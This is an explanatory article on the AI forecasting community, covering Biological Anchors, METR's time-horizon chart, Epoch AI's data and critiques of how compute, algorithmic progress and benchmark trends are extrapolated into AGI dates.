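# Critiques of the Shared Assumptions of the AI Forecasting Community

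## How AI forecasts are built and who builds them

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, and what will follow when it does. They pay the most attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI differ a good deal, so a forecast date is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. Some forecasters ask instead about transformative AI, which they define by its effects, as AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

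A few research groups produce many of the forecast dates in this field and much of the data. Critics argue that these groups all assume that computing power drives AI progress, that a straight line on a logarithmic plot can be extended into the future, and that a model's test scores predict its effects in the world. They add that forecasters with similar backgrounds are poor checks on one another. If they are right, several forecasts that point to the same few years may provide little more evidence than one. The criticism may well apply to some groups and assumptions more than others.

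### The main groups

The compute-based models come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose founding donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The organisation, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, says it has supported AI safety research since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then on its staff, wrote Biological Anchors, a report estimating how much computing power a transformative model would need and when someone could pay for it.

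Epoch AI supplies much of the data. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the group began in 2021 as volunteers gathering information on hundreds of machine learning models. It now keeps databases of chips, data centres and training runs, tests new AI systems, and models AI's effect on the economy. At its launch, Epoch said it was collaborating closely with Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, though Epoch AI's *Our Funding* also mentions contracts with large AI companies such as Google.

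METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies AI agents, systems that carry out long sequences of actions on a computer. It aims to find out whether the companies building these agents are on track to lose control of them. Its best-known product is a chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Cotra now works there.

The AI Futures Project is a small non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. It wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, and it maintains a public model that calculates forecast dates from assumptions about AI progress.

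Two further groups collect opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which its *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 to create the panel. AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed published AI researchers since 2016.

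### The terms, and how to read the charts

Forecasters measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the number of operations used to train it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

METR's chart shows a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time on METR's task suite, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. People often misread this as how long the model can work. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes, and it fails about half the tasks of that length. The 80% time horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

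The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from the model's results on many benchmarks. The units are a convention, like degrees of temperature, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 and GPT-5's score of 150 are meaningful only relative to other scores on the index.

Many of the quantities in these forecasts grow by multiplication, so the charts use logarithmic axes. Suppose the longest task that AI can complete takes a person 1 minute in the first year, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes in the years after. On an ordinary axis, the step from 8 to 16 is eight times as tall as the step from 1 to 2, so the line looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal heights represent equal multiplications, so every doubling has the same height and the five points form a straight line. This is a log-linear trend with a doubling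 time of one year. If the trend continues for four more years, the longest task will be one that takes a person 256 minutes, or more than four hours.

A straight line on such a chart therefore represents exponential growth, and a gap that looks small may be a very large factor. Technology writer Ramez Naam, a critic of the forecasts, concedes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. At one doubling every four months, steady growth would close it in a little over two years. If the line on a logarithmic axis bends upwards, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the growth is superexponential.

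The ECI can be plotted without a logarithmic axis. According to Naam, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. A steady yearly gain in ECI points therefore means much the same as a steady doubling of the time horizon.

### A forecast in five steps

The chain of inference runs from computing power to social effect. All the figures in the following forecast are invented.

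The first step is to estimate how fast compute will grow. A forecaster finds that the training compute of the largest models has grown fourfold a year and assumes this will continue. If the largest training run today uses 10^26 FLOP, the largest in three years would use 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

In the second step, the forecaster adjusts for better algorithms. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters call this fall in the compute needed algorithmic progress, and she estimates that it is threefold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives twelvefold annual growth in effective compute.

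Third, she relates the result to a measure of capability. She finds that in the past, each twelvefold rise in effective compute came with an eightfold rise in the 50% time horizon, which is three doublings a year, or one every four months. The best current model has a horizon of ten hours.

In the fourth step, she extends the measure to a threshold. She decides that a model with a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, could replace an engineer at an AI company. That horizon is 200 times the present one, or between seven and eight doublings away, which gives her a date 31 months from now.

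The fifth step is to infer the effects on research, work and society. From that date she infers that AI companies will run thousands of such engineers, that research will speed up, and that other firms will automate most office work within five years. The five-year estimate rests on a separate judgement about diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into ordinary use and the changes in work this requires. It does not follow from the first four steps.

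Changing one number at a time shows which assumptions the forecast is most sensitive to. The date moves by only nine months if the right threshold is 10,000 hours, a fivefold error, but by almost two years if the doubling time is seven months rather than the four she assumed. It moves by about a year if compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold. If no time horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to replacing an engineer, the calculation gives no date.

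### Where the groups rely on the chain, and where they part

Few forecasts go through all five steps. Biological Anchors worked mainly with the first two and took its target from comparisons with the brain. METR's chart plots time horizons against model release dates, not compute. Anyone who extends the chart still assumes, even if they don't say so, that whatever drove past growth will continue at the same pace, and compute was a large part of that.

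Even so, analysts disagree about how much of the recent progress compute explains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and it attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI itself. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because spending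 covers far more than training runs. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The groups are more doubtful about the third and fourth steps than their critics sometimes acknowledge. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight curves fit four measures of AI capability. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, but several faster-than-linear curves fit each of those three about equally well, so the analysis could not determine a growth rate. Epoch AI also warned that the three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that progress elsewhere may have been slower.

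The AI Futures Project relies most on the fourth step. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, called METR's trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. In the same update, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for full automation from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses" and that they did not know which time horizon would be enough for full automation, or whether any finite one would be.

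METR's report on Anthropic then moved them again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, named it as the biggest reason they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Epoch AI designed an index, Anthropic adapted it, METR measured Anthropic's progress partly with the adapted version, and the AI Futures Project based a forecast on METR's estimate. The four organisations therefore do not provide four independent pieces of evidence on this point.

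The same episode suggests that forecasters do not always predict faster progress than occurs. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of this much AI-driven acceleration by November below 4%, even on its most aggressive settings. METR's staff had also expected less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports (Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) that Ryan Greenblatt of METR had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR's estimate is sound, both groups underestimated the acceleration.

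In principle, the surveys bypass the chain. Respondents state a probability or a year and may reach it however they like, though some probably have METR's chart in mind. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a round that asked about that chart directly. The answers vary widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

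AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024, and the results were published in September 2026. The survey drew 1,580 usable responses from nearly 20,000 invitations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Its results appear below with two other forecasts, one of them from *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027.

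| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would sooner keep only its AI researchers than a team of the best human ones without AI | Likely during 2027, if no one deliberately slows development |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| AI Impacts survey (Portfolio) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
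| AI Impacts survey (Portfolio) | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |

Part of the spread comes from the definitions, and the AI Impacts answers are almost two years older than the AI Futures forecast. The gap between the last two rows is harder to explain. Both rows come from one survey and describe milestones that sound nearly alike, yet their dates are 56 years apart. The paper reporting the survey says the reason is unclear. Forecasters who agree about the first four steps can still differ by decades about the fifth, which Alexander treats as a separate question. He gives even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them.

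### The critics

Critics of AI forecasts object for different reasons and often disagree with one another. The economists among them focus on the last step, where firms have to reorganise before a capable machine changes output or employment, and some also question how much of the measured progress is due to AI and how much to money. Those in machine learning question what benchmarks measure and whether more compute will keep producing the same gains. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might come after human-level AI, contrasts this view with forecasts that extrapolate the past decade's growth. In the report's description of the view, AGI might have profound effects, but they would be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and would arrive slowly enough for societies to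 adapt. Naam makes a narrower, empirical objection, that the tasks AI completes reliably in records of its use inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those in the benchmark charts.

Statisticians ask whether a trend is based on too few AI models and how many other curves would fit the same data. Scholars of science and technology study how forecasts attract money and shape policy, which may help bring about what the forecasts predict.

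Some of the most detailed criticism comes from within the community. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal found that one LEAP question had asked panelists to predict the panel's later judgement, while the published report presented their answers as beliefs about AI progress. titotal recommended asking for the probability directly. The institute that runs the survey corrected its wording but maintained that the error did not change its main findings.

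## Dividing the compute needed by the growth of compute

Biological Anchors was one of the first serious attempts to forecast a date from growth in compute and better algorithms, the first two steps of the chain. Cotra (2020), who released it as *Draft report on AI timelines*, described the estimates as "very much in flux" and said the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Scott Alexander, in a 2022 review also called *Biological Anchors*, still expected the report to affect millions of dollars in funding. He put Open Philanthropy's funds at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety.

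Cotra asked in which year an AI project could afford enough compute to train a transformative model. By this she meant a single model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were running. The calculation needs a distance and a speed. The distance is the gap between the compute available for a training run today and the compute a transformative model requires. The speed is the yearly growth in effective compute. Because the growth multiplies, the division uses logarithms:

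years = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The formula is useful only if compute is what limits AI progress. Epoch AI set out the case for that assumption in a 2022 guide to the report. Many successful algorithms were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute to run them on. Training compute had also grown by a factor of about ten billion since 2010, while algorithms had become only 44 times as efficient since 2012. The 44-fold figure came from image recognition, which later proved a poor guide to progress in other kinds of AI.

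### How much compute is needed

Nobody knows how much compute a transformative model would require. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing it. Her answers, the "biological anchors" in her report's title, depend on what is counted as part of that computation.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. This came to about 10^27 FLOP, which Cotra raised tenfold, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor counts the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed, on average, as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.

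Three further anchors assume a neural network that does as much computation per second of experience as the brain. They differ in the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Training takes more compute when the effect of a change takes months to show rather than seconds, because the model then needs months of simulated experience for each lesson. Cotra's short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium one from there to about 12 days, and the long one from there to about 32 years. The genome anchor also starts from the brain's processing power, but it gives the model only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

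Epoch AI's guide lists the median requirement and the weight Cotra gave to each anchor. All the requirements assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Median compute needed (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
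| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The highest median is thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the lowest. Cotra considered the effective horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her report.

### How fast projects could afford it

Cotra expected spending on training to rise quickly until 2025, then to double every two years until a single run cost 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She expected the price of compute to halve about every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. Algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

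After 2025, higher spending multiplies effective compute by about 1.4 a year, falling prices by 1.3, and better algorithms by 1.3 to 1.4, for a combined factor of roughly 2.5. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. A target of 10^35 FLOP, close to the medium-horizon anchor, is twelve orders of magnitude higher. Growing 2.5x a year from 2020, effective compute would reach that target in 30 years, in 2050.

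Cotra's own calculation used the whole range of targets. For each year, she estimated how much compute a project could afford and added up the probability of all the targets below that amount. This gave her a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by the end of the century. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid false precision. The simple division gives the same year partly by luck, since it ignores the rapid growth before 2025 and the later ceilings.

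In this model, algorithms improve at the same pace however capable AI becomes. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, changed that assumption in his 2023 *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* by letting AI take over part of the research, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Alexander doubted that Davidson's feedback loop could explain why AI was progressing faster than the original forecast, because AI had barely begun to speed up its own development. Eight months later, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

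### The early objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he argues with an imaginary Open Philanthropy. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers get 20 watts of power, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be informative. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that averaging several such comparisons makes the mistake more elaborate without correcting it.

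Yudkowsky also argues that the more researchers understand about building minds, the less compute they need, and that the biggest reductions come from paradigm changes nobody can date in advance. Cotra's steady halving of the compute requirement is meant to cover such improvements. Yudkowsky applied it to the past and calculated that it implies programmers using 2006 methods could have matched the Go-playing system AlphaGo with only 8 to 16 times the compute. In 2006, researchers had no working way to train very deep networks, and he did not believe that much extra compute could have made up for this.

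Yudkowsky also thought 2050 was too late, since knowledge accumulates and the easiest route to AGI keeps getting easier. His imaginary opponents object that an estimate cannot be both uninformative and predictably too late. He grants them "some justice" and replies that we can learn very little about dates from the biological method, and that his belief that its dates are too late comes separately, from his own view of AI. His critique of the method therefore shouldn't be credited with predicting shorter timelines. He declined to name a median year, though he accepted that his behaviour implied one well before 2050.

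Yudkowsky also made a more specific guess, which looks poor today. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Developers have since built models much more capable than GPT-4, but they also changed the training methods, so this progress isn't a clean test of his guess.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, whom Alexander quotes, had a different complaint, that Cotra's model looks complicated but its output depends heavily on one or two inputs. The main one, in nostalgebraist's view, was Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. If it continues indefinitely, there will eventually be enough compute to meet any target, even rerunning evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that AGI seems likely to arrive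 before Moore's Law ends.

nostalgebraist also briefly criticized a second weak input, Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had written that, of the four main components of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress", and her estimate came mainly from a single paper on image classifiers. nostalgebraist did not fault her for admitting this, but thought she had spent her time on the wrong things. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) likewise observed that most of her work had gone into the distribution of compute requirements, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and doubted that the report's arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

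Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it treated the halving time for prices and the rate of algorithmic progress as fixed numbers, when both were uncertain and could change over the years. Suppose a forecaster thinks algorithmic progress is equally likely to be 1.3x or 3x a year, while physical compute grows 2.8x a year. Gaining twelve orders of magnitude would then take about 21 years at the slower rate or 13 at the faster one. If she enters a single rate halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, the model returns about 16 years, and the result doesn't show the 50% chance she gives to 13.

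Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared Cotra's assumptions with forecasts from a tournament on existential risk. The tournament's superforecasters also differed substantially from Cotra on hardware costs, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency, the three trends that determine how fast effective compute grows.

### What the later data showed

In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's model against Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Most of his findings also apply to Cotra's model. According to Alexander, both forecasters came close on spending and the price of compute, so they had more or less foreseen the data centre boom. Neither accounted for training runs getting longer. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 1.3x a year, while Epoch estimated about 3x.

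Alexander gives total annual growth in effective compute as 3.6x in the forecasts and 10.7x in Epoch's data. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude would close in about 22 years at the lower rate and about 12 years at the higher one. This illustration holds the target fixed, whereas the real forecasts spread their probability over many targets. The 3.6x figure also calls for caution, because Alexander uses the same number for Epoch's growth in physical compute alone, and Cotra's trends after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5x.

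Even so, the figures support his diagnosis. If the forecasts' total was 3.6x and algorithms contributed 1.3x, physical compute contributed about 2.8x. Replacing only the algorithmic factor with 3x raises the total to 8.3x and closes the gap in 13 years, which accounts for nearly all of the ten-year difference.

Cotra's reasoning shows how the error arose. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a leading system of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She argued that researchers can work directly on improving the score on a narrow benchmark but cannot do this for a model nobody has built, and that such a model might need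 advances in vision, language and motor control together. She said that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and that some readers would adjust the other way.

Her caution explains less than half of the error. A halving every 16 months is about 1.7x a year, and at that rate the twelve orders of magnitude would still have taken 18 years. The larger problem was using image classification as a guide. Alexander cites later research showing that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks, where most of the simple gains have already been made, and hard ones. He counts matching AlexNet as easy and frontier AI as hard. Whether a single multiplier can describe such uneven progress is a separate dispute.

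When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave AGI in 2030.

### Does the method deserve the credit?

Alexander thinks Cotra was right that compute would drive AI and that progress would be smooth enough to measure. He is encouraged that correcting one or two inputs yields a useful forecast, but accepts that getting one input wrong can ruin the whole project. His verdict deserves some scrutiny because his own AI 2027 belongs to the same forecasting tradition.

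The rerun is weaker support than it first appears. Alexander says 2030 matches "the current vibes", meaning the prevailing opinion among people who follow AI, so the agreement is with other forecasts, several of which rely on the same Epoch data. The corrected date also comes from Davidson's version, which includes a feedback loop, so it does not show that Cotra's simpler model would have given 2030.

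A reader who reviewed *Draft report on AI timelines* makes a better case for the framework. The reviewer compares it to a climate model because anyone can enter their own assumptions, and says that even someone who thinks data is scarcer than compute can express that view in it. This flexibility helps to organise a disagreement. But it also means that the framework gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills in the numbers, so most of the information in the answer has to come from the inputs.

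The anchors are the inputs most open to doubt. Alexander argues that their oddities hardly matter, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel and the most plausible one lies near the average. Critics of his defence reply that two absurd estimates can cancel without making the one between them any sounder. Alexander passed on a detail in *Open Thread 422* that strengthens their case. The commenter David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that Cotra had put machine learning about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain in efficiency, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same figure twenty years earlier or later. At 3x a year, algorithms improve by more than nine orders of magnitude in twenty years, so a method whose result barely changes over that time is little guide to the algorithms of 2020.

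METR's time horizons don't show which anchor was right either. Alexander believes they rule out the short-horizon anchor, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and AGI has not arrived. But METR measures the length of task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long the effect of a change takes to show during training. A model that learned mainly from short-horizon feedback, such as predicting the next word, might still complete tasks lasting hours.

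Alexander judges that Yudkowsky was wrong about a change of paradigm. No shift as large as the one he thinks Yudkowsky meant has occurred, and the most notable break, the rise around 2024 of models that use extra compute while answering, seems to him too small to count. But Yudkowsky wrote that even a modest advance within deep learning would undo Cotra's calculation if it more than halved the compute needed every two years, and Epoch's figure of 3x a year is more than twice that fast. By that standard, his objection to the assumed rate has held up well. His stronger claim, that AGI would arrive by a route the model could not represent, remains untested.

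Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, defended the report on other grounds. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms and argues that the method is useful for setting limits on the date of AGI. On that reading, an early arrival would not count against the report, because training one enormous model is a brute-force route and someone may find another that needs less compute. But Cotra also published probabilities, and she thought the near-term ones were too high because regulation or some other obstacle might intervene. If today's shorter forecasts are right, her adjustment went in the wrong direction.

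Some critics go further and suggest that social pressure fixed the answer before the calculation began. Yudkowsky cites an old generalisation by the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always place strong AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's estimate of 2050 was exactly thirty years away, and Yudkowsky suspected that a loosely constrained input like algorithmic progress had made that date easy to reach. A blunter criticism, which came up again after Alexander's retrospective, is that a report written inside a large funder was never likely to reach a conclusion that would shock the funder. Alexander remarked that Cotra's smaller errors all pointed in the same direction as the large one, which social pressure or honest caution would explain equally well.

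Some evidence counts against the suggestion. A commenter with inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy, writing under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, recalls that Biological Anchors was the only one of its reports with a median of about thirty years. A report on statistical priors gave a much later date, and Davidson's gave a much earlier one. In 2022 Cotra also moved her forecast to 2040, which was only eighteen years away. Under Platt's rule it would have been 2052. Neither point rules out a milder form of pressure, since Davidson's report appeared in 2023, when an early date was easier to publish than in 2020, and nobody knows what Cotra would have written elsewhere.

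All these judgements assume that 2050 was too late. Even the model's defenders agree, but AGI has not yet arrived, so this is unconfirmed. If it arrives in the 2050s, the original median will have been about right, but only because anchors that were far too low offset the underestimated growth. At Epoch's rate, training runs in 2026 would be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is past the median of the lifetime anchor. They would reach the short-horizon median in about 2029 and the long-horizon median in about 2034. Cotra puts three quarters of her weight on the anchors from short to long horizon, so most of her guesses about the compute needed will be tested within eight years if growth continues at this rate.

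## Counting better algorithms as extra compute

A forecaster who enters 3x a year for algorithmic progress is treating better algorithms as if they were additional chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write this convention as

C = A × T

Effective compute is the product A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. C is an index of capability, scaled so that it would rise in proportion to T if algorithms never improved.

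Researchers cannot observe A directly, so they measure capability and training compute, estimate how much of the improvement compute should have produced, and attribute the rest to algorithms. If this year's best model used four times as much compute as last year's but performs as well as last year's methods would have with twelve times as much, A has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional workers and machines do not explain. The estimate of A also includes the effects of everything the researchers left out, such as better training data, and any mistake they made about the effect of compute.

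The convention implies that a better algorithm multiplies everyone's effective compute by the same factor. A threefold improvement would help a university group with a few chips proportionally as much as it helps OpenAI, and it would keep its full value if compute stopped growing.

### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

The best-known estimate of A for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. This amounts to a roughly 22,000-fold gain over the whole period.

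Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements that add up to this figure. They have ties to the forecasting community. Neil Thompson of MIT worked on both papers, and Open Philanthropy funded the second.

They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the older method would need to match the newer one. They first ran ablations, in which researchers undo one improvement at a time and retrain the model. They took a small Transformer, the 2017 design that underlies today's language models, and varied five components, including the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training). They recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same error on text it had not seen. Most of the improvements had a compute-equivalent gain of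 less than 2x.

They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that processes text one piece at a time. All the improvements combined gave a gain of 7.9x over the LSTM, but multiplying the separately measured gains had predicted 21.7x. The improvements partly overlap, so multiplying their separate gains overestimates total progress.

For improvements that were hard to test at this scale, they used figures from other papers. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, contributed about 2x, better datasets up to 3x, and better ways of splitting text into pieces about 1.6x. The total came to about 76x, almost 300 times too small to account for the 2024 estimate.

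### Why the gain grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether some improvements are worth more at larger scales. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results each design achieved at each level of compute. The error that remains above an unavoidable minimum followed a power law for both designs:

LSTM: excess error = 39.7 × T^−0.067

Transformer: excess error = 86.2 × T^−0.093

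On logarithmic axes these are two straight lines, and the Transformer's is steeper. The horizontal distance between them, which represents the compute-equivalent gain, therefore widens as compute increases. Setting the two errors equal shows that the gain grows as T^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about T^0.39, where T is the Transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in T therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

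With these coefficients, an LSTM would need about 15 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP, about 220 times as much at 10^19 FLOP, and about 3,200 times as much at 10^22 FLOP. The gain grows with scale even though the Transformer is the same algorithm in all three cases. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale and the convention would hold.

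Most of the other improvements fit the convention. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the refinements made to the Transformer since 2017, the exponent fell only slightly, from 0.093 to 0.089.

They identified another change that depends on scale, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule in 2020 that favoured larger models. In 2022, the team behind a model called Chinchilla found that developers should increase model size and training text equally. The older rule wastes little compute at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but wastes more at larger scales.

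Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 levels of compute, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and could account for a gain of 3,360x. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributed 352x, the Chinchilla correction 3.7x and everything else 2.6x. These gains multiply, so their shares are calculated from logarithms, and the first two, both scale-dependent, make up 88% of the total. The total implies progress of about 2.1x a year, compared with 2.8x in the 2024 paper. This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which might come from better data, many small improvements or an error in the slopes.

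The gain from better algorithms is much smaller for anyone with little compute. At 10^16 FLOP, it might be only about 20x for the whole period. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from Moore's Law over ten years at 32x, so at that scale hardware may have improved more than algorithms did.

### Progress compared with what?

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the algorithm chosen as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, increasing compute in line with the historical trend. Although the algorithm never changes, its measured efficiency rises by about 63% a year when the reference is an LSTM and stays at 2x when the reference is an ordinary Transformer.

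A figure such as 3x a year is therefore incomplete without the older algorithm and the level of compute used in the comparison. Steady progress relative to a method from 2012 doesn't guarantee any progress relative to today's methods. This differs from the usual worry that researchers might run out of ideas, because the measured rate could stay high for years after they did.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

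The largest Transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters and took about 10^17 FLOP to train. The figures for 2023 therefore come from extending the curves across roughly five orders of magnitude, so a small inaccuracy in the slopes makes a large difference. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction while holding fixed the error measured at 10^16 FLOP. The total gain then ranged from 485x to 35,860x, which includes the 22,000x they had set out to explain.

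The statistical fit is good, so the main risk is that the LSTMs were badly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to train Transformers at large scale, and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Better settings might give the LSTMs a steeper slope. In a similar case, an optimizer that researchers had long considered inferior for Transformers performed almost as well with the right settings.

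Cunningham and colleagues consider it proven that C = A × T is the wrong model. They seem right to reject the general claim that one multiplier applies at every scale. The gain from LSTM to modern Transformer rose from 7.9x to 29x between two error levels at or near the scale of the experiments, so that result needs little extrapolation. The figures for frontier models, including the 88%, are much less secure. The study also stops at 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and on models that reason at length before answering. Nobody has shown whether those improvements depend on scale in the same way.

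### Estimates from published models

The alternative to retraining old designs is to compare models that companies have already released. This covers models near the frontier, but developers may have decided how much compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms were. Parker Whitfill, now at METR, raised this problem of selection bias in a 2025 note on the 22,000x estimate.

If teams with efficient methods settle for smaller training runs while teams with poor methods compensate by using more compute, their models will perform about equally well. A researcher who compares them will conclude that compute makes little difference, and will give algorithms too much credit for the improvement over time. If the teams with the best methods receive the largest budgets instead, the researcher will give algorithms too little credit. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill's correction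 could reduce estimated progress by about an order of magnitude. Reducing the total by that much would leave about 2,200x, or 2x a year, which is close to their own reconstruction.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, found a partial way around the problem. They looked at families of models that one developer had trained with the same data and algorithms but different amounts of compute. Within a family, only compute can explain why one model is better than another. They fitted the equation

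capability = k × log(training compute) + b

and used the families to estimate k, the effect of compute. The yearly rise in b among frontier models then measures better algorithms. Dividing that rise by k converts it into compute, and the result was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

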